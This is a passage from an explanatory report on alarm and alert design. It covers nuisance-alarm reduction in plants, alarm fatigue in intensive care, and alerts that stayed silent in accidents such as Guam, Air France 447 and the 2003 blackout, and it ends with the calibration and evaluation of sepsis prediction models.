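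| Outlet pump stopped | Production slows | Restart it | An hour | Keep, low priority |
| Low flow from outlet pump | Production slows | Restart it | An hour | Combine with the alarm above |
| Pump bearing warm | Pump fails eventually | Book a repair | Weeks | Send to the maintenance team |

This reduces the six proposed alarms to two. The operator loses no information she could have used in time, and the response at the 99 percent level is faster than she could have given. Priority here depends on the consequence as well as the time available, unlike in the cockpit alert levels.

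The review should include several operators. One person's opinion is a poor reason to delete an alarm, because operators may disagree about whether it is useful even when they have all just seen it. Atkinson ran two training scenarios on a realistic simulator and asked experienced operators to rate each alarm. Of 13 who rated the same alarm in one scenario, five said it needed an action, three said it needed a check, four merely noted it, and one called it a nuisance. Agreement among the operators was only 0.18 in one scenario and 0.20 in the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none beyond chance.

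A full review takes a lot of work, but the IChemE Safety Centre says that an existing plant can start with its "bad actors", the alarms that most often sound unnecessarily. According to Chemical Engineering, removing a few of these can greatly reduce the overall load. But bad actors may come from faulty sensors that set off alarms all day, so fixing them can lower the average alarm rate while leaving the next flood almost as large. Reducing a flood usually requires changing how alarms behave when a major fault occurs.

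The team can test proposed changes before making them. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests using the alarm log from the past month or year to work out what operators would have seen under the new settings. The same log can show whether an alarm the team plans to delete was ever the first sign of a real problem.

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* argues that alarm management is essentially a design issue, because problems are much harder to fix later. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that an existing site may need to cut its alarms tenfold to meet EEMUA's recommendations. It also warns against considering only the number of alarms, since operators still need to understand the state of the plant.

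### Ways to quieten an alarm

Some alarms are worth keeping but sound too often. If a tank's alarm sounds at 90 percent and the level hovers there, small ripples can switch it on and off dozens of times. A deadband prevents this by setting a different level for the alarm to clear, such as 88 percent. It doesn't delay the first alarm, so it is often the first thing to try. But if the tank normally sits at 89 percent, one ripple could leave the alarm on all day.

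A delay timer delays an alarm until the reading has stayed above the limit for a set time. This prevents alarms for brief spikes, but real alarms come later.

Grouping combines alarms that share a cause or a response. When the outlet pump stops, the operator could get a single "pump stopped" alarm, with the low flow and low pressure listed beneath it. This reduces the number of separate alarms without removing the details. A second fault in the same group may go unnoticed because the group's alarm is already on, so a new fault should make the alarm sound again. Arranging the display by category can also help. In Uhack's experiment, people acknowledged and responded to alarms faster with a categorical display than with a chronological list. The later article *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* recommends a categorical display.

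State-based suppression turns off alarms that are irrelevant in the plant's current state. A low-flow alarm is useful while a pump is running, but not after an operator has stopped the pump for cleaning. Reising and Montgomery think plants will need methods like this to meet the upset limit. However, the method depends on correct information about the plant's state. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a shut valve as open, and a suppression rule that relied on that signal could have turned off the wrong alarms.

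Shelving lets an operator temporarily hide a bothersome alarm, such as one from a faulty sensor that nobody can repair until morning. There is usually a time limit, after which the alarm returns. Without one, the alarm may stay hidden long after the sensor is repaired, and the next shift may not know that it is missing. The number of shelved alarms is worth tracking because a long list suggests that operators are compensating for poor alarm design.

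### What a delay timer costs

Suppose the tank's 90 percent alarm sounds 400 times a month, mostly because of ripples. With one pump filling the tank, the level rises by 1 percent a minute, so the operator has ten minutes before the tank overflows. With two pumps it rises by 2.5 percent a minute, so she has four minutes. She needs three minutes to stop the pumps. These figures are invented, but an engineer could get real ones from the alarm log and a few simple tests.

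| Delay | Alarms per month | Warning time with one pump | Warning time with two pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 10 min | 4 min |
| 10 seconds | 120 | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 50 s |
| 30 seconds | 30 | 9 min 30 s | 3 min 30 s |
| 1 minute | 12 | 9 min | 3 min |
| 5 minutes | 4 | 5 min | None, because the tank overflows first |

A 30-second delay is worthwhile because it removes 370 alarms a month and still leaves the operator half a minute to spare with both pumps running. A one-minute delay removes only 18 more and uses up that half minute. With a five-minute delay and both pumps running, the alarm would sound a minute after the tank had overflowed, even though the same delay seems safe with one pump. A designer therefore has to set the delay for the fastest plausible rise in the tank's level rather than the usual one.

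The timer may also take longer than its setting. If ripples move the reading up and down by half a percent, it can keep dipping below 90 for a while after the true level has passed that mark. Each dip restarts the timer, as a brief glance at the road restarted the attention timer in Ford's cars. The 30-second delay could last a minute with one pump, but with two it would run only about 12 seconds over, which still leaves the operator just over three minutes.

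### Alarms at the bedside

Hospitals have a similar problem called alarm fatigue, in which staff become desensitised to alarms because most are false or unimportant. In the most detailed count, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in five intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013.

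The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear about 2.6 every ten minutes, not counting alarms from neighbouring beds. In a refinery, that rate would be too high to count as manageable under EEMUA's guide, even though it is an average for ordinary days rather than the rate during an alarm flood.

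Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8 percent of them false. The figure excludes other alarms, such as those for blood pressure. Reviews often quote wider ranges, such as the 85 to 99 percent in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, which counts clinically insignificant alarms as well as false ones. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to need treatment, leaving about a dozen for longer episodes.

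Drew and colleagues found several causes that a hospital or manufacturer could fix. A monitor could miss heartbeats and give a false alarm when the signal was weak in some electrical leads, even though another lead showed the heartbeats clearly. Using all the leads would reduce false alarms without delaying true ones. Alarms for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can persist for years, could be set to sound only when the rhythm starts or stops. The manufacturer had made this alarm a silent message by default, but the hospital had changed it to a beep. The researchers also recommended adjustable delays for some alarms and prompts to help nurses adapt the settings to each patient.

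Some technical messages seem routine but are too important to remove. If interference makes the heart signal too noisy, the monitor first shows a silent "artifact" message. If the noise continues, it stops checking for abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones, and sounds a warning. If a hospital silenced that warning as just another equipment alarm, nurses would think the monitor was still checking for these rhythms.

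### Fewer alarms or safer patients?

Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* notes that in 2014 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, made alarm safety a national goal.

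Reducing the number of alarms in a hospital does not necessarily make patients safer. The hospital could quickly halve the number by widening the limits on every monitor, but some of the lost alarms might have been important. It needs to know whether staff now respond better to the remaining true alarms, and whether that outweighs any problems the monitors now miss.

Deaths are too rare for a trial to answer this quickly. Suppose a missed or ignored alarm seriously harms one patient in 1,000, and a new alarm policy halves that risk. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. The five units in San Francisco treated 461 patients in a month, so they would need more than eight years to fill one group. A small trial could also fail to detect a doubling of the risk, so a finding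 of "no increase in deaths" is only weak evidence that the policy is safe.

Fewer alarms can still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as saving staff time. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* cites an estimate that intensive care nurses spend 35 percent of their working time responding to alarms. If that is even roughly right, removing useless alarms would free many hours for patients, a benefit best reported as time saved rather than lives saved.

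### Measuring whether an alert system works

Four measures together give a reasonable picture, in a plant, a hospital or anywhere else with a supervisor.

| Measure | A poor result suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per operator-hour | Too many alerts | It improves if someone deletes useful alerts |
| Share of alerts acted on | Many nuisance alerts | The operator may already have dealt with the problem |
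| Response time to true alerts | Overload or distrust | Pressing "acknowledge" quickly is not a response |
| Hazards found without an alert | Misses | The number depends on people reporting them |

An average alarm rate is a poor measure of floods. Suppose an operator gets 144 alarms a day, an average of one every ten minutes, but 100 of them come in a single ten-minute burst. The system is in flood for only 0.7 percent of the day, so it also passes the 1 percent limit. Even if this happened every day, the system would fail only the limit on the largest number of alarms in ten minutes. Any report should therefore give the peak as well as the average.

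*Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* (Dorgo, Tandari and colleagues, 2021) reviews the measures that plants and researchers use and discusses the focus on counting alarms instead of assessing their quality. Alarms are easy to count because the control system logs them, but judging whether an operator responded correctly takes more effort, and people doing safety studies often skip it. Atkinson notes that they commonly assume, without any real justification, that an operator will fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten.

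*Managing the unexpected* (2025) found, in a simulated formaldehyde plant, that some of the measures taken from logs of the process and of operators' actions predicted how well the operators would respond to alarms. A plant could collect such logs without interrupting anyone, but the result comes from one simulator and needs to be checked against real upsets.

The last measure in the table is the hardest to collect and the most easily forgotten, because an alert that never sounded leaves no entry in the alarm log. Someone has to search shift notes, repair records and accounts of near misses for hazards that set off no alert, such as a tank an operator happened to see overflowing or a patient a nurse found struggling to breathe beside a silent monitor. This search matters most in the months after a team removes alarms, when the first measure will look most favorable.

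## Why detected hazards go unreported

When a hazard sets off no alert, the sensors may still have detected it, although people tend to assume they missed it. The information may have stopped on its way to the supervisor. In Tempe, it stopped at action suppression, a delay that Uber had chosen deliberately. It can also stop because someone has switched the alert off, the alert depends on an optional feature, the software treats the sensor's readings as invalid, or the alarm program has stalled. Sometimes the readings are too muddled to show what is where. An automatic control can also correct for a fault so well that nothing looks wrong until the control reaches its limit.

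### Guam: an alert switched off as a nuisance

Early on 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill while approaching Guam's airport in the dark. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's accident summary, *Boeing 747-300*.

The FAA's radar facility on Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is flying too low. It gave no alert because staff had switched almost all of it off. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff prepared new settings in March 1993 to get rid of numerous nuisance alerts. These settings confined the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring covered less than 4 percent of the area within 55 nautical miles, and the approach to the airport lay outside it.

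Local, regional and technical staff had reportedly agreed on this as a temporary measure, but nobody documented the agreement. The settings took effect in February 1995, and a new version of the software carried them over in April 1996. In between, a facility evaluation noted that the warning was operating but inhibited, and mentioned a notice to pilots that investigators could not find. The inhibition stayed in place for two years after the evaluation.

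The investigation found that a working system would have alerted controllers about 64 seconds before impact (reproduced in FAA, 2022), three times as long as the Washington controller had in 2025. The radar controller had already handed the flight to the tower and stopped monitoring it, so he would have had to pass the warning on. Even if that had taken 20 seconds, the crew would have had more than 40 seconds to climb.

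The NTSB mainly blamed the crew's handling of the approach and listed the inhibition and the FAA's poor management of the system as contributing factors.

The nuisance alarms were a real problem. When the FAA restored the warning with adjusted settings 17 days after the crash, it still produced an average of 18 a day. At that rate, controllers would have had about 16,000 during the two and a half years the warning was inhibited, and one alert for a real hazard. By expected harm, the warning was still worth having, since a crash that kills 228 people is far more than 16,000 times as bad as a needless alarm. But a controller who had heard that many needless alarms might not have reacted to the real one.

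A better compromise would have been to inhibit the warning only in the small areas where safe traffic kept triggering it, show controllers where it was off, and give the setting an expiry date. This would have taken some staff time and left some nuisance alarms. The FAA evidently could do much of the work quickly, because it retuned the system in 17 days once it had a reason to.

### The 737 MAX: an alert tied to an optional extra

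Vanes on either side of a Boeing 737's nose measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the pilots are supposed to see the message "AOA DISAGREE", but on most 737 MAX aircraft this message could not appear.

Boeing said in May 2019 that it had intended the message to be standard. But the display software showed it only on aircraft with an angle-of-attack gauge, which airlines could buy as an option. Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017, a few months after the first deliveries. The company decided that the missing message did not affect safety and planned to fix it in a later software update. It told the FAA and the airlines only after the first fatal crash.

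That crash was Lion Air flight 610, which killed all 189 people on board on 29 October 2018. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right. A flight-control function called MCAS, which relied on a single vane, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had both readings, and the difference between them was clear evidence that at least one was wrong.

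The message might not have saved flight 610 once it was in the air. The pilots already had several other warnings, and this one would not have included anything about MCAS or how to stop it. The mechanics probably needed it more, after the previous evening's flight, when another crew landed the same aircraft safely with the same fault. That crew reported disagreements in airspeed and altitude, and the mechanics worked on other parts of the system. The Indonesian investigators counted the missing message as a contributing factor because it could have led the mechanics to the vane.

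The message was missing by mistake, not because anyone had weighed false alarms against misses. Feeding two conflicting readings into an aircraft without the optional gauge could have caught the mistake. Testing every configuration soon becomes a lot of work, since ten independent options give 1,024 combinations. But one extra test with every option removed would have exposed this fault, and such a test should expose most alerts that depend on something the customer didn't buy. The FAA required a working message on every MAX before it let the aircraft return to service in 2020.

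### Air France 447: readings treated as invalid

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, describes how ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled and falling.

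The stall warning depended on the angle-of-attack vanes. When the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, the software treated the vanes' readings as invalid, because a vane needs enough airflow to measure reliably. This prevented false warnings, for example while an aircraft was moving slowly on the ground. At about 35,000 feet, however, flight 447 stalled so severely, with its nose so high, that the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped.

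When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose, the readings became valid, and the stall warning sounded again. A confused pilot could easily have thought that pushing forward was causing the stall. It is hard to know how much this affected him, since the crew had also failed to recover during the 54 seconds when the warning was working properly.

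The BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings should behave at very low measured speeds. One possible rule is to keep the warning on until valid readings show that the stall has ended. Another is to consider altitude as well, so that the system doesn't treat an airliner in flight as if it were taxiing. Either rule would cause more false warnings when a sensor fails. On a Lion Air flight, for example, a faulty angle-of-attack vane set off a false stall warning that lasted for most of the flight.

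A simpler option is for the system to tell the crew that the stall warning is no longer available, much as a hospital monitor sounds a warning when interference stops it from checking heart rhythms. The crew of flight 447 would have had one more message to read in an already confusing cockpit, but less reason to think the stall had ended when the warning stopped.

### FirstEnergy: an alarm program that stalled

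On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in northern Ohio cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The control room of FirstEnergy, the local utility, had received no alarms for almost two hours beforehand, according to the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004).

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 | Alarm program stalls |
| 2:32 | Another utility phones about a line that briefly disconnected, for which FirstEnergy's operators have no alarm |
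| 2:41 | Main server fails, and the backup takes over with the alarm program still stalled |
| 2:54 | Backup server fails |
| 3:05 | First of three major lines fails after touching a tree |
| 3:08 | Computer staff finish restarting a server, but alarms remain out of action |
| 3:32 and 3:41 | Two more major lines fail |
| 4:06 | Loss of another line starts an uncontrolled cascade |

The server failures automatically triggered pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who began repairs but didn't tell the operators. After the restart, the staff didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room realised that anything was wrong with the computers. An alarm screen with nothing new on it normally means that the grid is fine.

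FirstEnergy's backup server was a sensible protection against broken hardware, but it helped little against a software fault because the stalled program moved to the backup along with everything else. The blackout had other causes, including that FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines and did not understand its system's weaknesses well.

The usual remedy is a heartbeat signal, a small test message that the system sends at regular intervals. A separate device checks for it and alerts the operators if it doesn't arrive. With a test alarm every five minutes, FirstEnergy's operators could have learned by about 2:20 that their alarms had failed, about 45 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. The test has to go through the alarm program itself, because a server can respond to a status check while the program on it is stuck.

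A heartbeat adds little to operators' workload if they don't see or hear it. A test alarm that beeped every five minutes would by itself produce two alarms every ten minutes, about double the target for a process plant in normal operation. The watching device should therefore make a sound only when a heartbeat fails to arrive. Lost messages will cause some false alerts, but the designer can reduce these by having the device wait for two missed heartbeats instead of one. With five-minute intervals, this longer wait would still have allowed a warning to FirstEnergy by about 2:25.

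### LaGuardia: seven vehicles, two radar targets

Shortly after 11:37 p.m. on 22 March 2026, a regional jet operated by Jazz Aviation for Air Canada hit a fire truck on the runway while landing at New York's LaGuardia airport. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital. The truck was leading a group of seven vehicles to an emergency at a terminal, and a controller had cleared them to cross the runway.

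LaGuardia's surface monitoring system, ASDE-X, combines radar with transponder signals and is meant to alert controllers to runway conflicts. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) explains why it gave no alert before the crash. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, so the system relied on radar. The vehicles were waiting close together, and their radar returns kept merging and separating. At the time of the crash, the controllers' display showed only two targets for the whole group. ASDE-X could not establish reliable tracks for the vehicles, so it could not predict that one of them would collide with the jet.

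Yet the same system correctly turned on the red runway entrance lights in front of the truck, the kind of status lights that Japan is installing. These lights need a good track of the aircraft, but the tower's alert also needed information about the truck.

| Seconds before collision (approx.) | Jet | Truck and tower |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 287 feet up | Red entrance lights come on in front of the stationary truck |
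| 20 | 130 feet up | Controller clears the vehicles to cross |
| 17 | 87 feet up | Truck starts moving |
| 12 | 30 feet up | Controller first tells the truck to stop |
| 7 | Main wheels touch down | Truck has crossed the holding line |
| 4 | Brakes and reverse thrust come on | Controller repeats the instruction to stop |
| 3 | | Red lights go out |
| 2 | 400 feet from the crossing | Truck enters the runway at 30 mph |

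The truck passed the holding line while the lights were still red, and the NTSB has not explained why it did so. The truck had almost reached the runway when the lights went out, as they are designed to do two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches each crossing. One of the truck's crew remembered hearing "stop stop stop" on the radio but not knowing whom the controller was addressing. When he heard the call again with the truck's name, he noticed that they had already entered the runway.

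An alert in the tower might not have prevented the crash. The system could hardly have predicted that the truck would cross until it started moving, 17 seconds before the collision. Five seconds later, the controller was already telling the crew to stop. Five more seconds might have been enough for the truck to stop or for the jet to abandon its landing, but the crew might also have misunderstood a call made sooner.

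The cause remains undetermined, and the NTSB was still investigating in October 2026, according to AVweb's *Business Jet Takes Off Without Clearance At LaGuardia*. Staffing may also turn out to matter. One controller was transmitting on two frequencies while his colleague dealt with the emergency at the terminal. The NTSB found that having two controllers on duty was consistent with the night schedule. A government source later told CBS News that two others had gone home early (*LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision*).

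It is reasonable to withhold alerts based on doubtful tracks, because a false alert in a tower could lead a controller to send an airliner around unnecessarily. Gertz (2007) describes tests of the runway lights at Dallas/Fort Worth, where false tracks, split tracks and sudden jumps in position in the surveillance data sometimes made the lights operate wrongly. Engineers added checks that flag unreasonable data before the lights' control software uses it. But a system that withholds a collision alert can still report that its tracks are uncertain. A message such as "unresolved vehicles near runway 4" would have been true at LaGuardia, and the controller could have read it before deciding whether to clear the trucks to cross. At Haneda, the tower at least had a silent yellow warning on its screens.

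That message would also appear on many quiet nights when vehicles were just parked together. Transponders address the ambiguity directly. Ten months before the crash, the FAA's *Improve Airfield Safety with Vehicle Movement Area Transmitters* (2025) encouraged airports to fit them voluntarily. After the crash, the FAA (2026) announced that it would spend $16.5 million on transponders for about 1,900 of its own airport vehicles. That is roughly $8,700 per vehicle, or about $61,000 for a group of seven, if fire trucks cost the same to equip.

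Of the 35 large US airports with ASDE-X, 26 told CBS News that they used transponders on at least some vehicles (*LaGuardia runway crash highlights importance of transponders on airport vehicles*). Rick Castaldo, a retired FAA engineer who helped install the system, attributed the missing transponders to cost. As a cheap stopgap, Boston, Denver and Milwaukee require any truck without a transponder to get permission before going near a runway. The agency that runs LaGuardia has since decided to put transponders on its vehicles there and at Kennedy and Newark airports.

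Transponders can't solve the whole problem because they don't show whether a controller has cleared a truck to cross, and a person who wanders onto a runway won't be carrying one. Transponders can also make anything without one easier to overlook. An unequipped vehicle appears as an anonymous blue diamond on ASDE-X screens and doesn't appear at all on the cheaper surface displays that the FAA is installing at other airports.

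### Automation that hides a fault by correcting it

A system can also hide a problem from its supervisor by compensating for it. Don Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued in *The "Problem" with Automation* (1990) that many accidents blamed on too much automation come from too little feedback. He compared an autopilot with a human first officer. If an aircraft kept pulling to one side, the first officer would probably mention having to correct for it more and more. The autopilot would make the same corrections without reporting them until it couldn't correct any further.

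One of his examples was China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power in its outer right engine over the Pacific in February 1985. While the crew tried to restart the engine, the uneven thrust was turning the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot held the wings level by steering further and further left. The aircraft was also losing speed, which made the correction less effective. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the 747 rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. Nobody died, but two people were seriously injured. In its 1986 report, the NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and cited over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

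The freezer has the same weakness. Suppose its compressor normally runs for 20 minutes an hour. As frost builds up, the compressor runs for 30 minutes, then 45, then the full 60, while the food stays at −18 °C. The temperature alarm stays silent until the compressor, already running constantly, can't keep up and the freezer starts to warm. A display of the compressor's running time would have shown the problem weeks earlier.

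Norman wanted feedback of this kind to be continuous and unobtrusive, so adding another alarm would not be enough. A supervisor who can see how hard the automation is working can notice a trend long before it crosses a threshold. She can also understand a failure more quickly because she knows what led up to it.

People are bad at watching things that rarely change. A 747's control wheels turn when its autopilot steers, but the China Airlines pilots missed this while dealing with the engine. Continuous feedback therefore probably needs a backup, such as a caution when the automation has used three-quarters of its available correction. The freezer would give this caution when its compressor was running 45 minutes an hour. Some of these cautions would be nuisance alerts, because a compressor also works harder in a heatwave and an autopilot in rough air. Delaying the caution would remove many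 of them, provided the fault develops slowly.

### Finding silent alerts before an accident

Investigators often discover that an alert was never given by rerunning the recorded data through the warning software. The NTSB reviewed simulations of the altitude warning for the Guam flight, and the FAA checked ASDE-X's data after LaGuardia. An operator of such a system can also rerun data from ordinary days to find hazards that the system recorded without alerting anyone.

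A search for unreported hazards needs a definition of a hazard that is separate from the alerting rule. If engineers search with the rule that triggers the alerts, they will find only the hazards that already triggered one. For a runway, they could list every occasion when a vehicle crossed within 20 seconds of a landing, whether or not the alerting software flagged it. They would then check whether the controllers got an alert in time and, if not, trace the data to the point where it stopped. Techniques that plants use to reduce nuisance alarms, such as delay timers and state-based suppression, need the same check because they can also hold back true alarms.

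A test needs a large sample to show that a system reliably reports hazards. If engineers replay 300 hazards and the system gives a timely alert for every one, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent (with 95 percent confidence). Most organisations have fewer than 300 real hazards on record, so they will have to include near misses and simulated encounters.

Logs also contain only what the sensors recorded. A replay of LaGuardia's data would show two targets near the runway and look harmless unless someone compared it with the video, which shows seven vehicles. An airport could check for missing targets without waiting for a near miss by lining up seven trucks on a closed taxiway one night and counting the targets on the screen.

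No single method finds every kind of silence.

| Why the alert was silent | Replaying logs | Heartbeat | Reviewing inhibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off (Guam) | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Tied to an option (737 MAX) | Finds it | Misses it | Only if the review covers conditions in the software |
| Readings treated as invalid (Air France 447) | Finds it, with simulated stalls | Misses it | Only if the review covers conditions in the software |
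| Alarm program stalled (FirstEnergy) | Only afterwards | Finds it | Misses it |
| Radar returns unclear (LaGuardia) | Only with video or similar records | Misses it | Misses it |
| Fault corrected automatically (China Airlines) | Finds it, if the log shows the corrections | Misses it | Misses it |

A simple heartbeat check would have found nothing wrong at Guam, where the software was running as its settings required. A more demanding test creates an artificial hazard for the sensor to detect and checks that the alert reaches the supervisor. The FAA did this after the Guam crash by flying aircraft at 23 sites to test the altitude warning. At Florence, South Carolina, it found a previously unknown area where the warning was inhibited. If that rate held across all 193 sites with the warning, about eight would have had such an area, though a single case is far too little evidence for a reliable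 estimate. Such flights are expensive, and the FAA had previously not required any check of the warning when it commissioned a new radar.

The FAA also recertified the warning at all 193 sites. At Fayetteville, North Carolina, it found that nobody had adapted the settings to a recently installed radar. This kind of review is cheaper than test flights and suits any organisation that lets people switch alerts off. The review should also cover inhibitions that the software applies by itself, such as the 60-knot rule on the A330.

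Such regular audits are less common than one might expect. The GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, reported in 2019 that the FAA had not assessed how effective ASDE-X was. According to AVweb's *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*, the National Academies review of the airspace around Washington found that the FAA had not consistently used the safety information it already had to identify new hazards.

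For each inhibition, the list should include the reason, the area or conditions it covers, the date it ends and the name of someone who can cancel it. The name may matter most. The evaluators who visited Guam in July 1995 found and recorded the inhibition, but the warning was still off when the crash happened two years later.

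## Alerts from predictive models and AI agents

The alerts described so far mostly follow rules written by engineers, such as a limit on a tank's level or a minimum distance between aircraft. A learned model instead uses a rule derived from past cases. Hospitals use such models to warn of illnesses that no single reading reveals. AI agents also run on learned models. They carry out long tasks on a computer and must decide when to consult the person in charge.

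### A score is not always a probability

Suppose a manufacturer replaces the freezer's temperature limit with a model trained on a million nights of data from other people's freezers. The model combines the temperature, the compressor's running time and the weather into a score from 0 to 100. The owner can read a score of 40 as a 40 percent chance that the door is open only if the model is calibrated, meaning that the door is open on about 40 percent of the nights that score 40.

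The cost formula needs a calibrated probability. Under the formula, the freezer should beep when the chance of an open door reaches about 2 percent. If the model's scores are five times too high, the freezer will beep when the actual chance is only 0.4 percent, and the owner will get a lot of beeps that aren't worth getting up for.

A badly calibrated model can still rank nights in the right order. Researchers usually measure ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score wouldn't change the AUROC, so a designer can't use a high AUROC to decide where to put the threshold.

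Calibration can also fail when a model moves to a new place. Suppose a hospital where 7 percent of patients develop sepsis trains a well-calibrated model, then passes it to one where only 2 percent do. By Bayes' rule, the second hospital should adjust the odds for each patient:

new odds = old odds × (2/98) ÷ (7/93)

A predicted risk of 20 percent, or odds of 0.25, becomes odds of about 0.07, or a risk of roughly 6 percent. This correction assumes that patients with sepsis look the same in both hospitals, and that patients without it do too. But hospitals differ in who they treat and how quickly they run blood tests, so the second hospital would have to check the model against its own records.

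### Sepsis alerts at four health systems

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

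In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation of the model (a test by people who hadn't built it) using about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model triggered alerts for 18 percent of patients but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis.

The first model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so an alert that follows the order gives her little new information. The alert can still count as a correct prediction, which makes the model look more useful than it is.

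Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model detected 60 percent of sepsis cases.

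| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to detect 60% of them | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |

The thresholds differ greatly, even though every site had tuned the model on its own data. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have flagged many more healthy patients with Michigan's 14.

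MetroHealth's alerts were more often correct than Michigan's, even though MetroHealth had the lowest rate of sepsis, which by itself should make more alerts false. The model flagged far fewer patients at MetroHealth who did not have sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients, it would flag about 50 at MetroHealth to find 11 with sepsis, and about 190 at Michigan to find 25. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay.

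The revised model did better than the original at every site. Only 7 to 14 percent of the patients the original flagged had sepsis. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original as of August 2025.

Michigan's 60 percent detection rate leaves out the 30 percent of patients with sepsis who met the criteria before the model could give a usable score. The model can't score people reliably in their first hour unless a blood count is available. Counting these patients as misses would lower the detection rate to 42 percent. Some of them were probably so ill on arrival that staff didn't need a model to notice. For the rest, a nurse who sees no alert should be able to tell whether the model has scored the patient as low risk or hasn't scored her yet. A label such as "awaiting blood count" would be enough.

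### Counting patients or counting alerts

The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Evaluators can check whether the scores of patients who developed sepsis ever crossed the threshold beforehand, or whether each score correctly predicted if the patient would develop sepsis in the next few hours.

Results differ greatly depending on whether researchers count patients or predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the revised Epic model had an AUROC of 0.86 by patient but only 0.62 by prediction. The share of true alerts fell from 14.5 percent to about 4 percent, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues similarly found that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

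Counting patients makes sense if an alert puts the patient on a watch list, since each patient needs to be added only once. Counting predictions better reflects what a nurse experiences if their phone buzzes every time a score is above the threshold. A patient who stays above it for eight hours could set off 32 alerts.

Hospitals can reduce this by silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues calculated that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. The silence would also block the alert for a patient who deteriorates two hours after a needless one. A sharp rise in the score should probably override the silence.

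### Better predictions and better care

An accurate prediction helps a patient only if it leads someone to do something useful that they wouldn't have done otherwise. Wong and colleagues checked part of this by comparing when the model flagged sepsis with when clinicians first showed signs of suspecting it, such as ordering antibiotics or a blood culture. Among the cases it caught, the model was ahead by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site. That is enough time to matter, but the study did not measure whether patients were treated sooner or were more likely to survive.

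The study's definition of sepsis adds some uncertainty. It counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to order both, it can therefore be counted as correct even when the patient doesn't have sepsis. If the model misses a septic patient whom nobody treats, the lack of an alert is also counted as correct. The sepsis rate at the four sites didn't change after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the alerts had little effect on how many patients were counted as septic.

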